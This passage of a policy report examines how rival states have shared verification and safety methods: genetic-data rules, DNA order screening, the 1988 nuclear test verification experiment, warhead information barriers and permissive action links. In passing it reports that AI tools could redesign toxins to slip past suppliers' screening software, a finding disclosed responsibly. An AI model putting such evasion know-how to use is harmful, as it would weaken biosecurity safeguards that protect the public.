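Both countries now treat their citizens' genes as a national resource. China moved first, with interim rules in 1998 and a fuller regulation in 2019. Yasinski's *China Clamps Down on Foreign Use of Chinese Genetic Material and Data* reported that the 2019 regulation would require foreign scientists to have a Chinese collaborator. In 2024 the government moved enforcement from the science ministry, which manages the umbrella agreement with the United States, to the National Health Commission.

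The commission issued revised rules on 11 November 2026, effective the same day. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) summarises them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China, and may use it for research only with a Chinese institution and the commission's approval. Sending material abroad requires approval and customs clearance. A guide from the National Health Commission requires the Chinese owner of data to report the transfer and give the authorities a backup copy before any foreign body receives the data. China cites smuggling as one security reason for the rules. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) describes a ring, broken up in 2025, that had exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women.

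Published accounts of the Chinese rules mention no exemption for safety research. The closest provision is a procedure for emergency and fast-track approval, according to 李 (2026), in *新修订《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则》公布*, a Chinese-language report from Xinhua. That could help in an epidemic, but an official would still make the decision. The rules cover human material, while separate biosafety laws govern viruses. This division is awkward in practice because a swab from a flu patient contains both the patient's cells and the virus.

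In April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access databases. These databases hold individual people's genetic and health records, and researchers must apply to use them. The bar depends on where an institution is, so it excludes a Chinese team studying dangerous side effects as well as one developing a product.

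The second limit is a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data. It prohibits Americans from giving China and the other listed countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, or to blood and tissue that could yield such data, even with names removed. The rule also restricts health, financial and location data above higher thresholds. It took full effect in October 2025, and both American limits were still in force at the start of 2026.

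Unlike the NIH bar, the Justice Department's rule has exceptions that allow safety work. It does not restrict pathogen data embedded in human genetic data, and it exempts exchanges under WHO's influenza framework and surveillance network, federally funded research, and much of the data that drug regulators need. A CDC scientist can therefore send a flu sequence to Beijing. The exemptions protect established channels for disease surveillance, but they do little for a university that wants to pool privately funded patient data with a Chinese hospital. The 2024 science agreement's optional mechanism for exchanging government data also does not remove the need for Chinese approval.

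### Codes of conduct and DNA orders

In July 2021, while the American and Chinese governments were quarrelling over Wuhan, Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security jointly published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. They had reworked a code of conduct that China and Pakistan proposed in 2016 to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, and scientists from about 20 countries helped with the revision. Under the guidelines' ten principles, scientists should consider how others might misuse their work, and institutions should train staff and manage risk throughout a project.

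The Tianjin Guidelines are not binding. The convention's members discussed them at a review conference in 2022 but did not adopt them. By this report's two tests they achieved little directly, since no data crossed a border and the guidelines contain principles rather than measurements. But they give laboratory managers in both countries a text that neither side can dismiss as the other's propaganda.

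Screening DNA orders comes much closer to a shared evaluation method. Companies sell made-to-order DNA by post, so somebody could try to buy the pieces of a dangerous virus. Suppliers that screen compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to fill it. A trade group whose members include American companies and China's BGI has had a common screening protocol since 2009. The International Organization for Standardization, to which the United States and China both belong, published a standard for DNA suppliers in 2024 that includes screening. IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, offers free screening software that any company can run.

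An attacker could use the list of dangerous sequences to learn what to look for, and biological tests of AI models raise a similar difficulty. The SecureDNA project uses encryption so that the screening service cannot read the customer's order and the customer cannot read the list. Its designers included cryptographers and biologists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Aarhus University in Denmark.

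Microsoft researchers faced the same problem when they found a weakness in screening. In October 2025 they reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that suppliers' software missed the altered genes. They had worked with the suppliers on a repair before publishing, and they gave the sensitive details to IBBIS, which releases them only to applicants it has vetted. Anyone can read about the weakness and how well the repair works without learning which sequences got through.

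Screening still has large gaps. An attacker needs only one supplier that does not check, and a small laboratory can now buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 presidential order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline.

Rules like these were easier to share than samples for several reasons. A country still has its code of conduct after sharing it, and no rival can patent it or use it to trace an outbreak. Universities, academies and companies wrote most of the texts, so no minister had to sign them. Countries also have an incentive to share screening rules, because each is safer when the other's companies refuse dangerous orders.

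Yet the rules were easy to agree on partly because they require so little, and samples are not always hard to share. Countries have shared seasonal flu viruses for decades with hardly any dispute, because WHO needs them twice a year to choose vaccine strains, every contributor gets the recommendation, and reporting another seasonal strain embarrasses no one. Disputes arose over H7N9 and the coronavirus, where the samples were scarce, commercially valuable or likely to lead to blame. A code of conduct avoids these disputes, but it doesn't let either side check how the other's laboratories operate. That would take inspections or records, and WHO was still asking about biosafety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories in 2025.

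## Can rivals agree on a measurement without revealing secrets?

The codes and screening rules that biologists wrote gave neither government a way to check the other's laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union went further with nuclear weapons tests in 1988, when each let the other's weapons scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. This Joint Verification Experiment served arms control rather than safety, although large underground tests had several times leaked radioactive material across borders, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), a memoir by one of the Soviet negotiators.

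### The dispute over yield

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground weapons tests to a yield, or energy release, of 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for industrial purposes, such as digging canals.

Accounts conflict on how the leaders chose the number. An American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons, and that Nixon talked the Soviets down from an agreed 200. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that Nixon proposed 100, and that the Americans then raised it because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. In both versions, the leaders chose the number without basing it on what instruments could measure.

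Both governments planned to check the limit with seismometers outside the other's territory. An analyst measures the P waves, which are the first to arrive from an explosion, and works out a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. A formula fitted to past explosions of known size then gives the yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants. The dispute was about the last term. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

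After the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. Its scientific panel agreed the next year that the figures needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine write that, with the best estimate of the correction, every Soviet test fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded 150 kilotons. Timerbaev, who kept a tally from 1985, counted 13 American inquiries about suspicious Soviet tests and 8 Soviet inquiries about American ones.

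The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula for estimating yields. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the US Senate would not ratify a treaty it thought nobody could verify. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

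American officials also made the uncertainty sound worse than it was. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A government that meant to cheat therefore could not count on the error falling in its favour.

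Paine and van der Vink also argue that the quarrel was largely a pretext, because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and feared that ratifying one limit would lead to a complete ban. Both had a stake, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which was pressing for limits on testing, and van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists. But a former Pentagon official wrote much the same in 1988, soon after leaving office.

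### Seismometers or a cable in the ground

Reagan's preferred alternative was CORRTEX, which measures the explosion from about ten metres away. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, shortening it. Instruments at the surface record the cable's length over a few thousandths of a second, which shows how fast the shock is spreading. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explains that the initial speed of the shock increases with the yield. The Soviet version had switches along the cable that the shock destroyed one by one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests*.

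The Reagan administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. That accuracy depended on knowing the set-up precisely. For yields near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which readings analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, readings from a 4.5-millisecond window gave an average of 110 kilotons, and a narrower window gave 60. Analysts knew which window to use because they had tested in granite before.

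Seismic estimates could also improve. An explosion sends out several types of wave, and if the errors in measuring them are independent, combining them reduces the total. With Z methods that each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

If two seismic methods each estimate an explosion's yield to within a factor of 2, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three such methods reduces it to about 1.5. Some of the seismic waves these methods use are too weak to record well at long range, so this improvement depended on having stations inside the Soviet Union. Calibrating the test site would remove most of the remaining error. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that on-site measurement would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

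Cochran, who worked for the NRDC, recalls that at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov offered to let foreigners set up seismometers around the Semipalatinsk site. The NRDC, a private group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences the next May, and they installed three stations while the two governments were still arguing about such access.

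### Two explosions in 1988

In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats negotiating in Geneva. Because neither side would accept the other's method on trust, they proposed testing the methods side by side on real explosions. The foreign ministers signed an agreement to do so in Moscow in May 1988. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States aimed to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

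The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side had its own team and equipment at both sites. An American military transport plane brought equipment to the Kazakh steppe, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured Kearsarge at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS added that Soviet seismometers, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, had measured the planned 140. The figures are compatible, because a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 can give a reading of 160 for a 140-kiloton test. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, told a Russian newspaper in 2005 that the true figure was 180, a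 clear breach. Under an understanding that accompanied the treaties, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, which was sensible because yields are hard to predict.

*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) uses seismic magnitudes to estimate the Soviet explosion's yield at 113 kilotons. The American government would not publish the official measurements, though a Soviet deputy foreign minister had reportedly said his side had no objection to publication. The two governments thus knew each other's results, while their citizens relied on leaks and seismologists' estimates.

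Further evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of these tests, a station in Norway had recorded the Lg wave, which travels through the Earth's upper crust. Van der Vink and Paine found that the yields estimated from these recordings were all within 30% of the announced yields, the accuracy the American government claimed for CORRTEX. The sample is small, but the signals were weak and recorded at great distance.

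### The 1990 protocols

The two governments signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, the Senate approved both treaties unanimously in September, and they entered into force on 11 December. The protocols settled the argument over methods by allowing both on-site measurement and seismometers. For any weapons test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use either or both, according to the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). Each country also opened three of its seismic stations to the other. One was at Obninsk, where the United States had proposed a station in 1979. After the Soviets accepted that proposal, the United States decided that its own export controls ruled out sending the equipment.

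The on-site method put foreign instruments within about 11 metres of a live nuclear weapon. A cable that close can pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse as well as the shock, and the pulse might contain clues to the weapon's design. The host therefore supplied a jointly approved type of device that cut off every signal unrelated to the yield. Both sides could test the device beforehand, but only the host triggered it.

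The protocol also included safeguards against spying devices hidden in the visitors' equipment. The visitors sent two identical sets of recording instruments. The host chose one for use and could inspect the other in private for up to 30 days. For the sensing cables, the host mixed the two sets at random and divided them into two new ones before choosing. If the visitors hid a device in both sets, the host could find it in whichever set it inspected. If they hid it in only one, they had an even chance of being caught at each test, and only about a 3% chance of escaping detection over five tests, assuming that the inspectors recognised the device. Both sides put seals on the chosen equipment, which protected the visitors against tampering by the host. After the explosion, the visitors made two copies of the data, and the host picked which one to keep.

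No Soviet test took place under these rules. The last one was on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaties entered into force, and the measuring rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after that. The limit had also lost much of its military importance. Before it took effect in 1976, both countries could test designs well above 150 kilotons, and at least the Americans had done so. That made the treaties easier to accept, so the scientists' achievement does not prove that the two governments could have agreed as easily on something that still constrained them.

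Even so, the experiment, unlike the civilian cases, suggests that rivals can build a common method despite secrecy and suspicion when both need the answer. The British team that measured the T-3 tokamak was confirming a success that its hosts wanted the world to know about. At Semipalatinsk and in Nevada, the hosts were weapons laboratories with secrets to protect, and a bad result would have counted as evidence of cheating. The two governments needed the answer for different reasons. The Reagan administration wanted on-site measurement before it would ratify. The Soviet Union stood accused of violations, and a Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that its negotiators also wanted "not to offend" Washington while larger arms agreements were at stake.

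Participants valued the contact more than the data. Mikhailov thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In early 1992 the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other for the first time. Hecker (2017), who ran Los Alamos then, describes the 1988 experiment as one of the steps that led to these visits. The contacts continued in later programmes, including the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange.

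### Measuring something that must stay secret

Under the 1990 protocols, the visitors learned the yield, which was tolerable because each side could already estimate the other's yields from abroad. Checking a warhead is harder because nearly everything an instrument could measure about it is secret. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena (2017)* notes that most treaties so far have verified the destruction of missiles and bombers, not warheads. To count warheads, an inspector must be sure that the object in a sealed container is real and not a decoy, while the owner must make sure that the inspector learns nothing that would help someone build or defeat such a weapon.

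An information barrier is equipment or a procedure meant to satisfy both sides by measuring something secret and releasing only an agreed, limited answer. In the usual design, a detector reads the radiation from a container, and a computer compares the reading, which nobody sees, with an agreed threshold. A light then shows green for "yes" or red for "no".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a container holds 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspector knows only that the amount is a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 16, each equally likely. The two sides agree to ask only whether there are at least 3 kilograms. The light shows green, which rules out 1 and 2 but leaves 14 possibilities, so the inspector has learned almost nothing about the design.

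Suppose the inspector may reset the threshold and ask again. "At least 9?" gives red, which leaves 3 to 8. "At least 6?" gives green, which leaves 6, 7 and 8. "At least 7?" gives red, which leaves only 6. Four answers, counting the first, have revealed the secret. Each well-chosen question roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so ten are enough to pick out one value from a thousand. The same arithmetic would apply to a pass-or-fail test of an AI model.

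Even a fixed threshold can reveal the mass if the true value lies close to it. Suppose the threshold is 3 kilograms, the container holds 3.1 kilograms, and the device's typical error (its standard deviation) is 0.2 kilograms. The light will then show green about 69% of the time, and an inspector who repeats the measurement often enough can estimate the mass from that percentage. The two sides therefore need to fix the threshold and the number of measurements in advance, and set the threshold well below the true value.

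With a low threshold, however, the owner of a 6-kilogram warhead could put 3 kilograms in the container, get a green light and keep the rest. The list of properties to test may also be sensitive if it is specific enough to describe a real warhead, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence (2017)*. Many researchers therefore prefer to compare the object with a reference warhead and report only whether the two match. This requires a genuine reference. One proposal is for inspectors to pick it at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack is unlikely to arm them with fakes.

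### Why nobody has adopted one

American and Russian laboratories built working information barriers. In 1996 the two governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, which studied how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its shape or composition. In August 2000 Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a plutonium weapon component and reported the results with coloured lights. Scientists at Sarov, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos, built another system with American support and demonstrated it to a joint audience in 2009. It tested whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. The Trilateral Initiative had ended in 2002, and neither government ever used the devices for treaty inspections.

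Politics explains part of this, since the Trilateral Initiative ended without an agreement requiring the devices. Joint construction also left a technical problem unsolved. The inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green for any object, while the owner fears a hidden memory that stores the secret reading. Joint design helps with both, as does building several identical copies, using one and letting the other side take another apart, as in the 1990 protocols. But once a device has measured a real warhead, the owner will not let the inspector take it home, so the inspector can never examine the copy that was used. Each side also wants to be the last to handle the device before it is used.

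Modern electronics make inspection harder still. The smallest parts of a digital chip measure less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography (2026)* notes that inspectors cannot currently examine such hardware completely. The Americans and the British can test verification methods with less risk because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified nuclear information. According to the Department of Energy (2017), they have tried out methods on actual warheads, knowing that a failure would reveal secrets only to people cleared to have them. Rivals do not have that protection if a method fails.

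Researchers have responded by trying to do without the computer. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested the main parts of a scheme proposed by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in which the secret never enters the electronics. Neutrons pass through an object and leave a pattern of counts in a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with the same total, which is all the inspector sees. If it is a decoy, the totals are uneven. To stop the owner from loading a pattern that suits a decoy, the inspector decides at random which loaded set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object being checked. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system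 using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed that a related method can also detect differences in isotopes, such as those in a decoy made of the wrong kind of uranium.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* replaces digital chips with analog circuits, which are simpler to inspect. In the experiment, the circuits measured only selected parts of the neutron signal and reliably distinguished depleted uranium from the highly enriched uranium used in weapons. This remains a laboratory result, and no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

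## When can a safety technology be given to a rival?

A government can help a rival make its nuclear weapons safer by sharing technology. The usual example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone without authority from using a weapon. A locked weapon is safer for everybody, including the country it would be used against, but the United States has shared this kind of technology with some competitors and refused it to others.

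### How the lock works

A nuclear weapon must receive certain electrical signals before it can detonate. A permissive action link blocks those signals until someone enters a code that higher commanders hold. Early versions were close to ordinary combination locks, and technicians could add them to existing weapons. A thief with time and tools might have bypassed them. Later designs disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, and engineers placed them so deep among the other components that a thief would probably wreck the weapon trying to reach them. Designing a stronger lock therefore requires knowing more about the weapon around it.

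The American lock grew out of a visit to NATO bases in 1960. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, recalled finding American bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by one young American soldier. Agnew helped convince Washington that a lock was feasible, and engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed it. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

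The lock does not protect against accidents. To guard against those, designers aim for one-point safety, which means that an accidental detonation of the high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. They also use insensitive explosives, which fire or impact is unlikely to set off. Both features are part of the warhead's basic design, so designers cannot simply add them later.

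### Ding's argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who also studies competition over AI, tried to explain the uneven American record in a 2024 article in the European Journal of International Relations. He argues that the difference depends on how complex the technology is. With a simple device, the idea is most of what the recipient needs. Competent engineers who hear that a weapon can carry a coded lock can work out the rest, so a government can share the idea in a speech.

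Sharing a complex safety device takes much more than describing it. Some of the know-how is tacit, so engineers on both sides have to work together. The device also interacts with the rest of the weapon, so the advisers must ask about the rival's design and may give away something about their own. Anyone who understands an advanced American lock is also closer to defeating one on a stolen American bomb. Ding argues that governments accept such contact only when earlier technical work has built trust between the scientists.

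Ding tests this on four cases. In the first, from 1961 to 1963, the United States shared the idea of the lock with the Soviet Union. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The speech, meant partly for Moscow, revealed that the locks existed and why the Americans wanted them, but almost nothing about their design. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to tell how much the speech contributed.

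The clearest case of refusal is Pakistan. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan to guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. But the administration had decided against sharing the locks, which were by then far more complex than those of 1962. Ding's argument would predict this refusal, because the two countries' weapons scientists had no record of working together. American lawyers also feared that sharing the locks would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping a state to make nuclear weapons unless it had tested one before 1967.

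Pakistani officers did not want Americans to learn the details of their weapons, and they suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapon. A supplier can hardly disprove this, because the buyer would have to understand every component to be sure. This fear does not arise when a rival shares only an idea and the recipient builds the device itself.

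### Russia, 1994 to 2007

The cooperation with Russia began with containers for plutonium. In November 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in the 1988 joint tests, came to Washington to ask for them and for emergency equipment. The next year the American government assigned Sandia to design a container that would protect pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, in a crash or fire. Although the container sits outside the weapon, its designers needed to know the size and heat output of Russian pits.

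*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) presents interviews in which several of the people involved described these early contacts. Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Sarov, remembered that after Chernobyl most Russian weapons specialists thought safety needed technical solutions that depended less on people following rules, and that they knew the Americans were ahead in this field. In Ilkaev's view, a visit to Sandia in December 1992 went well because the subject was "completely understandable and completely unclassified". Before leaving, the Russians asked to talk about taking warheads apart, a more sensitive subject, and Ilkaev warned that any cooperation on it would need careful management.

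Washington was slow to reply. In early 1993 Sandia went ahead with joint seminars, using its own money and with the State Department's permission. David Nokes, who led the work, said the laboratories chose "surety", their word for safety and security together, because it was a worthwhile subject that avoided most classified matters. In July six Americans met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg, where they agreed to hold workshops on risk assessment and secure transport and thought a glossary would be useful. By the end of September the two sides had 40 small projects under way, together worth $500,000, and the Americans had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists.

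The two governments then signed a formal agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, in December 1994. A joint steering committee with representatives of both governments approved the projects, which kept the scientists within limits their governments had accepted. Pregenzer, a Sandia scientist who had worked in the same field, writes in *Technical Cooperation in U.S.-China Relations* (2011) that the subjects included the safety of stored warheads, accident response, seals that show tampering and the ageing of explosives.

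One project, TOBOS, produced an automated system for monitoring warheads in storage and in transit. Engineers at VNIIA, a Russian weapons institute, designed it using only Russian technology and built a facility that simulated both settings. American specialists from Sandia then evaluated the design and the test results with them. The Russians therefore did not have to install American electronics near their warheads, and the tests did not require foreigners to enter a real depot. The Americans could judge whether the method worked without handing over a system of their own.

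TOBOS came close to a shared evaluation method, but the project ended in December 2008, just short of a test of the whole system. Ding's account of the Russian case ends in 2007, while Pregenzer writes that the agreement expired in 2005, so some of the work evidently continued after the agreement ended.

The Russian and American participants largely agree on why the early years went well. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic ministry, told Hecker that there would have been suspicion if only one side had benefited. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president who paid for the first projects, blamed the later decline on clumsy government involvement and on American companies and former officials who tried to profit from the relationship. The Russian security service then became less willing to tolerate foreign visitors. Hagengruber was defending a programme he had started, but his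 complaint partly fits Ding's argument, since trust came from particular people keeping their promises and could wear out when others took over.

### China, 1990 to 1999

China had asked for help with locks well before Ding's case begins. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with ties to the weapons programme, arranged for Agnew to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982. Agnew, by then a private citizen, brought back a request for permissive action link technology. Hecker recounts that the Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, and that Agnew thought this very short-sighted. That reason looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance covers states without nuclear weapons, and China had tested one in 1964. American law on weapons secrets was probably a more serious obstacle.

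American and Chinese weapons scientists still kept visiting each other. Five Chinese specialists, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, came to Los Alamos with Yang in 1988. Two years later, an American group toured Lop Nur and several weapons institutes. Three of its five members worked on foreign intelligence and only two were weapons scientists, which the Chinese apparently knew. When a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site in 1994, the Department of Energy refused.

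In October 1994 Hecker led a Los Alamos team to Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The hosts were particularly interested in intrinsic safety, the safety that comes from a warhead's design. Earlier that year, Hecker and colleagues had told the Department of Energy that China seemed to rely on strict handling rules for safety, and that its warheads apparently were not one-point safe.

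Safety and capability were hard to separate here, because the same series of tests improved both. The Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before they signed the test ban treaty. During the week of the visit, without Hecker's knowledge, they carried out one of these tests. According to a later history, it demonstrated principles for smaller, second-generation warheads, a step towards missiles that carry several warheads. In July 1996 they tested a device with insensitive explosives, a safety feature.

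Hecker recommended cooperation on warhead safety, along with basic science and the protection of nuclear materials. The State Department restricted the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised it. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), by the programme's project manager at Sandia, contrasts it with the Russian programme: the Chinese one was smaller and narrower, each side paid its own way, and no American money went to China. Hecker complained that the Los Alamos scientists lost their close ties with Chinese weapons designers because they could not follow up the subjects discussed at Mianyang.

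The programme did produce useful work. In the summer of 1998, Chinese and American scientists demonstrated a system for guarding and tracking nuclear material in a vault-type room at a civilian institute near Beijing. The Chinese supplied the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. This began a shared evaluation method, because both sides could see whether the combined system detected a loss.

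Other proposals failed because of secrecy or misunderstanding. The Americans suggested recording the tremors from mining explosions in both countries to help analysts tell mining from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined, because the data might have let outsiders work out the yields of past explosions. At a 1997 workshop on export controls, Chinese scientists asked questions that, in Prindle's view, showed they did not understand what membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group required.

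Chinese and Russian each use one common word for both safety and security (*anquan* in Chinese), so an offer to discuss one could easily sound like an offer to discuss the other. The Americans developed a joint glossary of terms for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Chinese weapons scientists were still reviewing it in June 1998, and contact between the laboratories stopped within a year.

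### The Cox report

A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, began by investigating the transfer of American missile and space technology to China. In October 1998 it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with documents showing that China held secret details of American warheads, including the W-88, which arms submarine missiles. The committee finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a version that May. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

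The committee also criticised the laboratory exchanges. According to *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999), it alleged that visits helped China to single out American weapons scientists as sources, that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and that the government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits. Di Capua, who worked in arms control at Livermore, replied that everyone who set up the programme had recognised the risk from the start and acted to limit it, and that the committee had ignored these precautions. Livermore was one of the laboratories under attack, but the reply does identify a gap in the committee's case, because the committee needed to show that the precautions had failed.

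A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence, reached a more moderate view. It found that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. It also urged a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, partly because they might benefit nuclear safety. Nobody showed publicly that China had obtained the information through the exchange programme. The FBI's chief suspect, Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos, spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, not to spying.

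Hecker writes that American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged exchanges after the report, and that the Chinese government cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. The report had hurt the Chinese scientists too, because many people in China believed that their country's celebrated weapons designers had merely copied stolen plans.

### How well does the argument hold up?

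Ding's four outcomes fit the theory, but four is a small number, and the United States was the giver in all of them. The cases also differ in what counted as sharing. The Soviet Union received an idea, and Russia took part in joint work on storing, monitoring and protecting warheads, while China and Pakistan sought, or might have received, the locks themselves. None of the Russian projects that Pregenzer lists involved a coded lock. The United States may not have openly given a rival an advanced lock in any of the four cases. The Russian case shows only that technical work can make it possible to discuss warhead safety.

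Fear of spying and domestic politics could instead explain why the technology was not transferred. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting for years before the State Department narrowed their programme in 1994. In that period, Hecker reports, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Officials had already kept the scientists away from the subject, so they had little chance to build the trust that Ding's argument requires. On this reading, politics prevented both the technical cooperation and the transfer, and the lack of cooperation did not cause the lack of a transfer.

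The attempts to restart the programme favour this explanation. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume work with the American laboratories. But the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter saying that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, supported resumption and could get colleagues in the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal", but they would not accept that the cooperation had also benefited the United States. Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006 before giving up. The people who knew the technical work best on both sides were willing to resume, but American politics ruled out the wording the general wanted.

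The Russian case gives Ding more support. Nokes recalled that in the early 1990s many American officials still regarded Russia as an enemy and that the bureaucracy was set up to prevent cooperation. The laboratories' seminars came before the agreement. But Washington cooperated partly because it feared that a collapsing Russia would lose control of its warheads, and it had no such fear about China. Russia was also closer to being an equal of the United States. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45, so the Americans expected China to learn more than it taught.

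Together, the cases suggest that technical trust is probably necessary for sharing a complex safety technology, but not sufficient. Governments first have to let scientists build that trust, and they can destroy it quickly.

Cases in which other countries shared the technology would be a better test. Hecker and colleagues thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with locks. Such help would fit Ding's argument well, because Russian and Chinese weapons scientists were running experiments together by May 1993. But the suggestion was only an informed guess, and little about this cooperation is public.

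### Do safer weapons invite more risk?

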